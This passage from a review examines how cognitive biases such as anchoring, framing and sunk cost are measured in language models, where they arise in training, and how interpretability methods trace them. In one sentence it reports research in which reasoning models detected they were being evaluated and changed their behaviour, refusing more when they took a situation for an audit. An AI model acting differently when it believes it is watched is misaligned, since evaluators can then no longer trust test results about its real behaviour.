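The named prompt contains the word "conformity", which tells the model what behaviour the study is about. A model could take the word as an instruction to conform without having read anything about Asch. The PsyAgentBench paper therefore treats recognition as only one interpretation, and proposes a further test with false names. If a model still conformed when the prompt called the task an anchoring study, the word "conformity" could not be the cause, but if it stopped, the word would be the likelier explanation.

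The sunk-cost result is some evidence that naming an experiment does not always act as an instruction to the model. Naming that experiment changed nothing, and the sunk-cost effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations of name, content and personality and at most 0.019 in the others. However, the model was also told that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective. This makes the right decision very easy, so the test might miss a sunk-cost effect that would appear when the choice is less obvious.

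Even when the prompt leaves out the name, the model may work out from the structure what is going on and not take the task at face value. The PsyAgentBench paper cites research in which reasoning models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, for example by refusing more requests when they took the situation for an audit. PsyAgentBench has not yet tested whether clues less explicit than a name are enough to make a model give the human answer.

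### When following the anchor is reasonable

Anchoring followed a different pattern. When gpt-oss-120b could recall the quantity, the anchor had no effect on its median estimate, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. For invented quantities, it more or less repeated the anchor. People fall in between because they usually know something about a quantity and use it to adjust away from the anchor.

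The PsyAgentBench paper gives equal weight to two readings of this result. The model may have a severe anchoring bias that its knowledge normally hides. Or, when a prompt asks for the price of a commodity that doesn't exist, an estimate close to the anchor may be the best one possible, because the anchor is the only information available. In 3% to 4% of the invented items, though, the model rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher.

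This second reading seems more plausible for these items, because no better answer was available. Inventing the quantity as a control removes any memory of the experiment, but it also removes the knowledge that a careful answer would draw on. A better test would use quantities the model knows a little about, or describe an invented one in enough detail to support a rough estimate.

Describing the anchor as random, as Jhang did with factual questions, would also help, because the anchor would then give the model no reason to prefer any particular answer, even when the quantity is invented.

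### Personalities, refusals and failed experiments

The personality sentence changed several of the results. With the disagreeable personality, naming the framing experiment reversed the effect, to −0.32 on the textbook problem and −0.46 on the invented one. The same personality eliminated conformity in all three models. The sentence described the model as comfortable disagreeing with others, so it may have worked as a direct instruction about the task.

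In the group experiment, the model divided points between members of its own group and another, although the groups were meaningless. The main finding was how often the model refused. With no personality, gpt-oss-120b refused 14.4% of the textbook trials when the prompt did not name the experiment and 23.8% when it did. With invented groups, naming the experiment lowered refusals from 19.4% to 10.0%. When the prompt named the experiment, the remaining answers modestly favoured the model's own group, but comparisons between conditions are unreliable because each lost a different share of its answers. The researchers nearly missed the refusals because the model wrote curly apostrophes and their program, which looked for straight ones, counted the refusals as formatting errors.

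Two more experiments failed for reasons that could affect other tests. In one, another agent did the model a favour and then asked for something costly. The model always agreed when told it was agreeable and almost never when told it was disagreeable, with or without the favour, so the test measured only the effect of the personality sentence. The other tested for the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. The model estimated how many others would agree with it, and the researchers compared its estimates with repeated answers from the same model. Those answers were nearly unanimous, so the model's moderate estimates looked far too low. This apparent reversal of the bias came from using copies of one model as the population.

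The conclusions about anchoring, framing, sunk costs and groups rest on gpt-oss-120b alone. Each condition had at most 160 usable answers, from repeated runs of a small set of items. These are enough to establish very large changes in this model, but not to show how common such changes are among language models.

### How much depends on the wording

The other rival explanation is that the model reacts to the wording, which requires no memory of psychology. Kraishan, like most researchers who use paired prompts, assumes that the control and treatment versions contain the same information relevant to the decision and differ only in the element that should trigger the bias. But adding or rewording a sentence also changes the prompt's length, vocabulary and emphasis. If a model is sensitive to these, the bias score will include their effects.

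Pagliaro (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested eight models for eleven biases, using paired prompts in several formulations, and calculated a Bias Strength Index. According to the summary in the PsyAgentBench paper, Pagliaro separated statistical uncertainty, which comes from variation between trials, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from the choice of wording. Systematic uncertainty was larger for most of the biases.

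The physicist Andrey Seryakov uses a ruler to explain why repeating a measurement doesn't remove every error. Measuring the side of a cube many times reduces the statistical error, but if the ruler's centimetres are the wrong length, every measurement will be wrong in the same way. He once bought two rulers in a bookshop and found that their centimetres differed. In a bias test, each wording of the prompt is like a different ruler, so running one wording a thousand times doesn't show what results the others would give.

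Suppose a researcher tests framing with four wordings and runs each one 100 times. The average shifts are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.35, so the mean is 0.20. If individual results have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the researcher treats all 400 as independent, the standard error is 0.5 ÷ √400 = 0.025. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.15 to 0.25, and the bias looks certain. But if each wording counts as one observation, the standard error is about 0.074 and the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.43, which includes zero. To narrow this interval, the researcher would need more wordings, because more runs of the same four would barely change it.

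Pagliaro's results were similar. Many effects of non-trivial size were significant in an analysis of individual trials but failed a strict test across wordings. Both findings can hold, because the model may reliably shift on the study's prompts while the study has too few wordings to show that it would shift on others. A claim that a model "has" a bias needs the stricter test, because users will word their questions in ways the researcher never tried.

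Two of Pagliaro's findings agree with PsyAgentBench. Sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible in all eight models, which makes the null result for gpt-oss-120b less likely to be specific to that model. Anchoring was also weak for factual quantities. Pagliaro did not compare prompts that name the experiment with prompts that don't, so we can't tell from the study whether recognising the experiment contributed to the effects Pagliaro found.

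Translation is a more drastic form of rewording. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* reports results for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on the same tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. In one task, the models had to choose the cards that would test a rule. People tend to choose cards that could confirm the rule. Only ChatGPT in Russian made this kind of mistake, and every other combination of model and language did better than people. Language also affected the answers to questions about word frequency, but that result is harder to interpret because translating such a question changes the words it is about.

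### An irrelevant story as a baseline

Measuring the effect of wording directly requires a change that shouldn't affect the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, irrelevant stories before moral questions. The stories were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, with subjects such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The idea came from disputed experiments in which pleasant smells made people more helpful and noise made them less so.

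The important feature of the design is that it has two baselines, one with no story and one with a neutral story. The difference between an unpleasant story and no story includes the effect of adding several hundred characters of text. The difference between an unpleasant story and a neutral one mostly removes that effect. These are the largest average effects of the unpleasant stories in each of three tests:

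| What changed | Compared with no story | Compared with a neutral story |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the moral action falls, in clear-cut cases | Over 30 points | Just over 10 points |
| Probability of judging an everyday action wrong rises | Over 20 points | Over 15 points |
| Probability of blaming everyone in a real-life dispute rises | 7.1 points | 4.5 points |

The first row comes from choices such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama 3.2 3B had the drop of over 30 points, and it became less likely to choose the moral action after any story, even a pleasant one. No model differed by much more than 10 points between unpleasant and neutral stories, so roughly two-thirds or more of Llama's drop came from the presence of a story. Without the neutral stories, researchers would have attributed the whole drop to the unpleasant content.

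In the second row, from Qwen3-4B, most of the effect remained after the comparison with neutral stories. Sensitivity to extra text therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, and how much it explains has to be measured separately for each model and task. Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters. GPT-4.1, the only large one, showed no reliable change when judging other people's behaviour.

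Few of the studies covered so far include a baseline of this kind. Malberg and colleagues' anchoring test adds a question to the treatment prompt and nothing to the control. Kraishan's finding that reasoning doesn't reduce the size of shifts is also limited, because the shifts may partly reflect a general sensitivity to wording. The direction of the shifts is some evidence that they aren't only a reaction to wording. If a model simply reacted to any change, we wouldn't particularly expect its estimates to rise after high anchors and fall after low ones.

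### Controls for a sound test

The prompt should not name the bias or the experiment, or tell the model that it is taking part in a psychological study. Researchers who want to know whether recognition matters can add one version of the prompt that includes the correct name and another that includes a false one, but they should report these results separately. Researchers should also count refusals separately in every version.

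Invented content guards against memorised answers. If only the names and numbers in the disease problem change, a model may still recognise its structure, so the new scenario should be about a different subject. An invented anchoring question also needs to give the model enough information to make its own estimate. Even then, invented content can't rule out that the model has learned a general rule about how people behave in such experiments.

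A test needs several wordings to show that an effect doesn't depend on one phrase. The wordings should differ in sentence structure and order as well as in synonyms, and the analysis should treat wording as a source of uncertainty. Extra background facts are a separate variable because they can change how hard the question is. Adding them reduced some biases in the battery by Knipper and colleagues.

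The remaining control is a neutral change of the same size as the treatment. In an anchoring test, this could be a sentence of equal length without a number, as in the slot-machine control in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. In a framing test, it could be a second positive description, such as "200 people will survive" in place of "200 people will be saved". The bias effect is the shift under the treatment minus the shift under the neutral change.

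Each bias needs only 30 prompts if one textbook scenario and one invented scenario are each worded five ways, and each wording has a control, a neutral and a treatment version. Writing changes that really are neutral takes more care. Shaw and colleagues had to remove stories about events such as a death in the family, because a recent bereavement might reasonably excuse someone from a duty.

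## What training experiments say about the source of the biases

A language model is trained in several stages, and a bias could come from any of them. The pretraining text contains many human judgments, including bad ones, so a model that learns to predict this text may learn to make the same mistakes. The bias could also come from instruction tuning, where people write some of the example answers, or from later training, where people often rate the model's answers. It could also be partly an accident, because random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can make models trained with the same recipe behave differently. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing one part of the training and keeping the rest the same.

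### Stronger biases after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions. One test measured the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes. The control prompt offers a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The treatment prompt multiplies both chances by four, which makes the $3,000 certain. The $4,000 option is worth more on average in both versions, but many people switch to the $3,000 when it is certain.

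Another test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. The models judged arguments about real things, such as diamonds and gems, and arguments of the same form about invented things, such as "zint" and "thade". The bias score is the share of treatment prompts on which the model chose the target answer, which for belief bias is the correct one, minus the share of control prompts on which it did.

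| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), tuned | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its pretrained version, but the two kinds of model were tested slightly differently. The tuned models gave their choices in writing, while the pretrained models tended to continue with more questions, so the researchers compared the probabilities of their possible answers instead. A low score may also mean that a model was not really doing the task. In a third test, which offered products at different prices, the pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every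 time, whatever it was.

Tuning may not have been the source in every case. When the prompt began with a few unrelated questions and answers in the right format, the pretrained Mistral's score for the certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's score without examples. The other pretrained models' scores stayed low. *Instructed to Bias* leaves open whether the biases began in pretraining.

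Later work shows how much the prompt format can distort comparisons between pretrained and tuned models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". When both versions of each model received the question in chat format, tuning seemed to make four of six models more likely to abandon correct answers. But most of the pretrained models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, which pretrained models can also handle, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four models.

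By contrast, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow hints of this kind. Prompt format is a plausible reason for the disagreement, though there may be others.

Gupta and colleagues also trained the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, it then followed hints at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. The small set could hardly have taught the model to follow hints. More likely, the model already tended to follow them, and the training extended that tendency to chat format.

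### Swapping the instruction data

If instruction tuning mostly brings out biases already present after pretraining, changing the instruction data should not change those biases much. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. The researchers tuned each pretrained model on Tulu-2 and, separately, on Flan.

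They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. This produced 12 new models to compare with the two tuned by the developers. The tests covered 32 biases, 30 from the battery by Malberg and colleagues and two from the earlier study.

Some biases changed a great deal with the seed alone:

| Model and bias | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Developers' version |
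|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo on Tulu-2, framing | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| OLMo on Tulu-2, status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| T5 on Flan, in-group bias | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| T5 on Flan, endowment effect | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.10 |

A researcher who trained OLMo only once could have reported either a strong status-quo bias or a strong reversal of it. Averages over the three seeds were steadier. Across all the biases, they had a correlation of 0.49 with the scores of the developers' version of OLMo and 0.59 with those of the developers' version of T5. Itzhak and colleagues describe the effect of chance as moderate, which is fair for the average bias. For an individual bias, though, a score from a single training run can be almost worthless as evidence about the training recipe.

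### The belief-bias puzzle

The researchers chose OLMo and T5 partly because their developers' versions differed so much on belief bias. These are the scores for valid arguments, with the retrained models averaged over three seeds:

| Stage | OLMo-7B | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| Developers' tuned version | −0.32 | 0.50 |
| Retrained on Tulu-2 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
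| Retrained on Flan | −0.23 | 0.10 |

Neither pretrained model showed the bias, but tuning moved their scores in opposite directions. Swapping the datasets did not reverse these directions, and all six retrained versions of OLMo scored below zero while all six of T5 scored above it. The effect of tuning therefore depended on something about the pretrained models.

Itzhak and colleagues propose that a latent bias forms in pretraining and shows up in answers only after tuning. But they inferred this bias from the tuned models and did not measure it in the pretrained ones, whose scores were close to zero. The two models may instead have differed in how they learned to judge arguments.

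OLMo's negative score may have little to do with beliefs. When an argument was about real things, the developers' version was 32 percentage points less likely to answer correctly if the argument was valid, and 53 points more likely if it was invalid. Both results would follow if the model had learned to answer "invalid" whenever an argument mentioned real things. A belief bias should have made it more likely to accept the valid arguments, because their conclusions were believable.

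### Measuring whole patterns of bias

One bias can't settle the matter, so the researchers compared complete patterns. They wrote each model's 32 scores as a list, the bias vector, and treated it as a point in space, so that models with similar biases lie close together. If pretraining matters most, models that share a pretrained model should form tighter groups than models that share instruction data. One measure of this is the silhouette score, which for two groups is the average over all models of

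s = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is a model's average distance to the others in its own group, and b is its average distance to the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

| How the models are grouped | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
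| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By an algorithm (K-means) | 0.104 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

K-means, which split the models into two groups without using information about their training, got a silhouette score no higher than grouping by pretrained model did. The researchers also tried longer vectors, with a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios on 30 biases. With these vectors, the silhouette score was 0.066 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.034 for grouping by instruction dataset, and the K-means groups matched the pretrained models with two exceptions.

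Pretraining clearly has more effect than the instruction dataset in this comparison, but the difference is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The groups based on pretraining overlap heavily, and models with different pretraining are only 12% further apart on average than models with the same pretraining. The paper also reports the Calinski-Harabasz index, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For 14 models in two groups, the share of variation between groups is index / (index + 12). The published values of 2.753, 1.651 and 1.069 give shares of about 19% when models are grouped by pretrained model, 12% by instruction dataset and 8% at random. So about four-fifths of the variation is between models that started from the same pretrained model. The experiment supports the claim that pretraining matters more than the choice of instruction dataset,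 but not the broader claim that pretraining mainly determines a model's biases.

### Is it the pretraining data?

The researchers' tuning method may have made pretraining look more important than it is, because lighter tuning probably leaves a model closer to where it started. To save money, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that the retrained models kept at least 85% of the gain from the developers' tuning on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But a model can recover the knowledge without recovering the biases. The developers' T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments and 0.86 for status-quo bias, while the versions retrained on the same dataset averaged 0.10 and 0.19.

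Itzhak and colleagues partly answer this objection with six models that other groups had tuned without LoRA, three based on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B. Six models are very few, but the pattern is the same, with a silhouette score of 0.096 for grouping by pretrained model and 0.014 for grouping by instruction dataset.

A shared pretrained model also means a shared architecture, the design of the network. OLMo reads text strictly from left to right, whereas the part of T5 that reads the prompt takes it in all at once. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Lost in the Middle* that this difference alone can produce or remove a bias. They trained small models from scratch on the same task, recalling lists of 64 random nouns in any order. GPT-2, Llama and an older type of network that also works from left to right tended to begin with the first words on the list, as people do. T5 was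 about equally likely to begin anywhere.

Llama 2 and Mistral both read from left to right, so reading direction can't explain why they form separate groups. They still differ in other design details and in their training data. To separate the effects of design and data, someone would have to pretrain one architecture on different texts, which the researchers ruled out as too expensive.

All four pretrained models are also small and old by 2026 standards. Developers now train models much more after pretraining, which could change how much each stage contributes to the biases.

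### What later training adds

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) followed a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, through each training stage that its developers released. It studied a simpler kind of bias, repeating one answer when many would do. Asked to choose a random popular butterfly, the instruction-tuned model said "Monarch" 30 times out of 30. The researchers counted a preference as a bias if one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. They then put the same question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and called the bias deep if the model mostly kept giving the same answer and shallow if it did not.

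| Stage of Olmo-3-7B | Questions with a deep bias | Questions with a shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After the final stage | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep biases were already in the pretrained model, while later training added many shallow ones. The instruction-tuned model's top answer matched the pretrained model's 62.3% of the time for its deepest biases, compared with 20.7% for its shallowest. If classic cognitive biases follow the same pattern, their source may depend on how well they persist under rewording. Pagliaro found that many of them persist poorly, which would suggest that a good number come from later training.

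The final training stage for many models is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Gupta and colleagues compared models just before and just after this stage and found that misleading hints had a larger effect afterwards in 12 of 13 comparisons. The same pretrained model can also become more or less susceptible to hints depending on how it is trained afterwards. A hint raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 or 16 points less in Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B than in Tulu 3, which other researchers built from the same pretrained model. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias, a tendency to side with particular countries, to the training after pretraining.

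The training stages are not fully independent, however. Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model to score answers, and developers usually build that model from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Gemma and Llama began with different leanings, and that the gap narrowed as they trained on more human preferences. A bias from pretraining can therefore re-enter through the reward model. The narrowing also suggests that short tuning runs may not show how much a long one could change.

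### Copied from people or a by-product of prediction

According to the inheritance hypothesis, models are biased because they learned from text written by biased people. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as a root cause of cognitive biases in models and cites the dataset-swapping study as support. That study can't support the claim, because it neither examined nor changed the pretraining text. Even if pretraining were the only source, it could produce a bias in two ways.

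A language model might show a bias such as anchoring because it copies human errors. Online text contains many estimates that were swayed by an asking price or a rumour, and a model that predicts such text well has to reproduce the pattern. Alternatively, the bias might be a by-product of learning to predict, and would appear even if every judgment in the text were sound. Numbers in a passage are usually related to the numbers that come later, so a good predictor should shift its guesses towards a number it has just seen. In a test with an irrelevant anchor, the same tendency would look like a human bias.

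In 2026, Owusu and Feldman found that anchoring falls as a model's confidence in its own answer rises, whether or not that answer is correct. This would be expected if anchoring were a by-product of prediction, since a predictor with little else to go on should rely more on the context. It also fits the finding that gpt-oss-120b ignored anchors for quantities it knew and repeated them for invented ones. But people also seem to anchor most on quantities they know little about, so a model that copied people might show the same link. Owusu and Feldman also found that post-training changes the strength of the link, so pretraining does not fix the amount of anchoring in a finished model, even if the tendency begins there.

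In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a model of about 10 million parameters with no human language, using only a million equations of the kind needed to value a gamble, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The model's internal representations of gains and losses formed a curve much like the one Kahneman and Tversky used to describe people, steeper for losses than for gains. A statistical model built on these representations explained 70.8% of the variation in human choices in a large set of gambles, compared with 51.5% for Kahneman and Tversky's theory.

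This is good evidence that something resembling loss aversion can arise without any human judgments to copy. It is weaker evidence that the model was biased, because the model never chose between gambles, and the researchers fitted the statistical model to the human choices. The fit still explained 61.4% when they deleted the answers from the equations and left only a random plus or minus sign, so it did not depend entirely on arithmetic. There was also some human influence on the results. The human-like curves appeared most clearly when the equations used numbers as often as they occur in real life, with amounts based on payments from British bank accounts. Those frequencies reflect how people live, but they are not errors of judgment.

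### An experiment to separate the two explanations

To tell whether a model copies a bias from human text or develops it as a by-product of training, researchers would need to change only the human judgments in the pretraining text. For anchoring, they could prepare three versions of one collection. The first would be ordinary text. For the second, they would take every passage they could find in which someone's estimate shifts toward an irrelevant number, along with all descriptions of anchoring experiments, and substitute passages of the same length and subject in which the number has no influence. In the third, the estimates in those passages would shift away from the number.

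Researchers would then train the same small architecture on each version with several seeds, give every model the same short instruction tuning, and test the models on new questions with anchors described as random. If models copy the bias from people, anchoring should be much weaker after training on the second version and might reverse after training on the third. If the bias is a by-product of prediction, training on the second version should make little difference.

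The third version is mainly a check on the second. No filter would catch every anchored judgment, since many are implicit in things like the course of a price negotiation. If anchoring survived in the second group of models, the missed passages might be the reason. But if the third version reversed the bias while the second left it intact, the researchers would know that such passages can shape a model's estimates, and that removing most of them did not remove the bias. The by-product explanation would then be much more likely.

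## What happens inside a model when a bias appears

Training experiments can suggest where a bias comes from, but they don't show how the finished model uses an anchor to produce an answer. To study that, researchers have to look at the model's activations. They can then ask whether people and models reach the same wrong answer through the same mechanism. Since a brain has neurons and a model multiplies tables of numbers, sharing a mechanism has to mean going through the same steps at some level of description. Two calculators with different chips share a mechanism if both multiply by repeated addition, but a third that looks up products in a stored table does not, even if it gives the same answers. Comparing mechanisms for anchoring therefore requires knowing the steps people go through, and psychologists have at least three accounts of them.

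### How psychologists explain anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the anchor, moves towards a more sensible value and stops too soon, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks a river is between 1,000 and 2,000 miles long would answer about 2,000 after a high anchor and about 1,000 after a low one. Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, point out that payments and warnings do not reliably reduce anchoring in people, which counts against this account. However, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that these measures can reduce it when people come up with the starting number themselves. Adjustment may therefore explain some kinds of anchoring but not others.

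Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall in 1997, which they called "selective accessibility". To judge whether a river is longer than 2,000 miles, a person considers whether it is about that long, and this brings to mind facts that fit, such as how many states it crosses. Those facts are still in mind when the person makes an estimate. In a later experiment, Mussweiler and Strack asked people to compare the average price of a car with a high or a low figure. Those who saw the high figure were then quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars.

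The third account, from Falk Lieder and colleagues in 2018, treats anchoring as an efficient use of limited effort. People adjust from the anchor in steps, but each step takes time and tends to improve the estimate less than the one before. A sensible person stops when the next step would improve the estimate too little to justify the time. Stopping there leaves some error, which should grow when time is more valuable and shrink when mistakes are more serious.

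The three accounts make partly different predictions:

| Explanation | More time to think | More knowledge | A number with no connection to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Less anchoring | Less anchoring, because fewer values seem plausible | Matters only if the person starts from it |
| Selective recall | Little change, because the person keeps using the same one-sided facts | Less anchoring once the person knows the answer, but some knowledge is necessary | Little effect unless the person compares it with the quantity |
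| Limited effort | Less anchoring, if the time is cheap | Less anchoring, because fewer steps are necessary | Matters only if the person starts from it |

The predictions about time are hard to apply to many models. A model that answers with a single letter runs through the same number of layers whether the question is easy or hard, so it can't stop early or adjust further. A model that writes out its reasoning can vary how much computation it uses, but Kraishan found that more reasoning did not make the shifts smaller.

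### Tracing an anchor through Llama

A language model splits a prompt into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the final token's numbers determine the probability of each possible next token.

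Activation patching tests which of these intermediate numbers affect the answer. One of Huang and colleagues' prompts asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. They traced prompts like this in four steps:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the whole conversation. The researchers store its activations at every token and layer, along with the probabilities for the start of its final answer.
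2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial numbers for selected tokens. These include the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of the question.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the stored activation for one token at one layer, such as the anchor at layer 5. The model then completes its calculation from there.
4. They measure how much closer this brings the model to its original answer, and repeat the process for other tokens and layers.

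The measure is

recovery = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. If the noise produces a divergence of 2.0 and restoring the anchor at layer 5 lowers it to 0.5, the recovery is 1.5, so the model must have been using that activation.

Huang and colleagues applied this to the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, using ten questions that had already produced anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the answer, but no more than the subject of the final question did. The model's own first answer, "Higher" or "Lower", had little effect. Restoring the anchor-related tokens helped only before the middle layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and mostly happens while the model is combining word fragments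 into units of meaning.

The experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Attention copies information from one token to later ones. Once the model has copied the anchor's influence to the end of the prompt, restoring the anchor token has no effect, even if the influence persists elsewhere. The result shows roughly when the information leaves the anchor's position, but not when it stops mattering. Tracing the final token separately could settle this, but Huang and colleagues averaged it with other unmarked tokens.

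The method also does not isolate the bias, because the clean run already contains the anchor and the noise hides the subject of the question as well as the number. A high recovery means that a token helps produce the model's usual answer, whether or not it pulls that answer towards the anchor. Researchers need a comparison in which only the anchor changes.

### Finding the pathways

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* makes that comparison. The researchers took 100 questions from a public collection of anchoring studies on people and gave each one nine possible answers, including the correct value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Each question followed a sentence in which a slot machine stopped on one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of Xs that had the same number of tokens.

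The model's preference between two of the nine answers serves as the measure:

m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor

These are the model's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. If m is lower with the anchor in the prompt than with the Xs, the anchor's score has risen relative to the correct answer's. The table shows the change in m, along with the shift in the model's average answer as a share of the range of options.

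| Model | Shift, low anchor | Shift, high anchor | Change in m, low anchor | Change in m, high anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | −0.112 | +0.134 | −1.28 | −2.29 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 | −3.69 | −7.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | −0.035 | +0.042 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

All four models moved towards the anchor, though the Llama models moved only slightly. The effect also depended heavily on the number of options. The tuned Qwen model shifted in the expected direction for both anchors on 66% of questions with nine options, but on only 2% with two. With two options, its average shifts were in the opposite direction, so a researcher who had used only that format would have reported a reversed bias.

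The researchers then looked for the connections that carry the effect. They treated each model as a network whose parts are attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) and feed-forward networks. There are too many connections between these parts to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated the effect of each. Roughly, they multiplied the change in a connection's signal between the control and anchored prompts by how sensitive m is to that signal. They ranked the connections by this estimate and tested the ranking by running the model with the top connections at their control values and everything else at its anchored values. The share of the effect that this undoes is

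(m with the top connections kept − m when anchored) ÷ (m in the control − m when anchored)

Suppose m is 4 in the control and 1 with the anchor. If keeping 5% of the connections brings m back to 3.4, the share of the effect undone is 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8. In the experiment, the top-ranked 5% undid between 41% and slightly over 100% of the effect, depending on the model and anchor. The same number of random connections undid almost none of it, so the ranking had identified connections specifically involved in the effect.

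About two-thirds of the top connections for low anchors were also top connections for high anchors, and a set chosen for one kind of anchor mostly worked for the other. The models therefore seem to have one set of pathways that pulls the answer towards whatever number is present. This is consistent with any of the explanations above. Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. In the pretrained Qwen model, using its own top 5% of connections for low anchors undid 92% of the effect, while using the top 5% from its tuned version undid only 29%.

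The pathways began mostly in the earlier layers in the Llama models, but mostly in the middle and later layers in the Qwen models. The Llama result agrees with Huang and colleagues, who traced only a Llama model. Anchoring therefore isn't shallow in language models generally, even if it is in Llama.

This design's main weakness is that the anchor is one of the nine options. A model that favoured any option whose number had appeared earlier in the prompt would score as anchored without estimating anything. The shift in the average answer doesn't rule this out, because extra probability on the anchor alone would move the average.

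### Does the whole distribution move?

We can tell whether a model copied the anchor or changed its estimate by looking at how it spreads probability over the possible answers. If it copied the anchor, the anchor's probability should jump while the probabilities of the other answers stay in the same proportion to each other. If its estimate changed, numbers near the anchor should also become more likely.

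In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo collected the data for such a test from six small open models, the largest with about seven billion parameters. For each prompt, he calculated the model's probability for every answer from 0% to 100% and used these probabilities to compute a weighted average of the answers. He asked the original question about African countries as well as questions about other groups of countries in the United Nations, and he used other pairs of anchors, always 55 points apart. In most cases, the average was higher after the high anchor. On the original question, Llama 2 7B's average rose by 63 points, more than the distance between the anchors and about three times the shift in people. He suspects contamination and leaves this question out of his ranking of the models.

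His results show that anchors affect a model's probabilities as well as its final answer. But we can't tell from an average whether the whole distribution moved. Suppose a model's average answer is 30%, and the anchor makes it put a fifth of its probability on exactly 65%, leaving the rest in the same proportions. The new average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 65 = 37%, the same as if every answer had moved up by seven points. The full set of 101 probabilities would distinguish the two cases.

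The significance test doesn't answer the question either. It compares the logarithms of the 101 probabilities before they are scaled to add up to 100%. If the high anchor made every percentage more likely by the same factor, compared with other text the model could write, the test would find a huge difference even though the model's preferences among the percentages hadn't changed. Valencia-Clavijo takes the direction of the effect from the average and treats the significance levels only as diagnostics, because the 101 answers are not independent observations.

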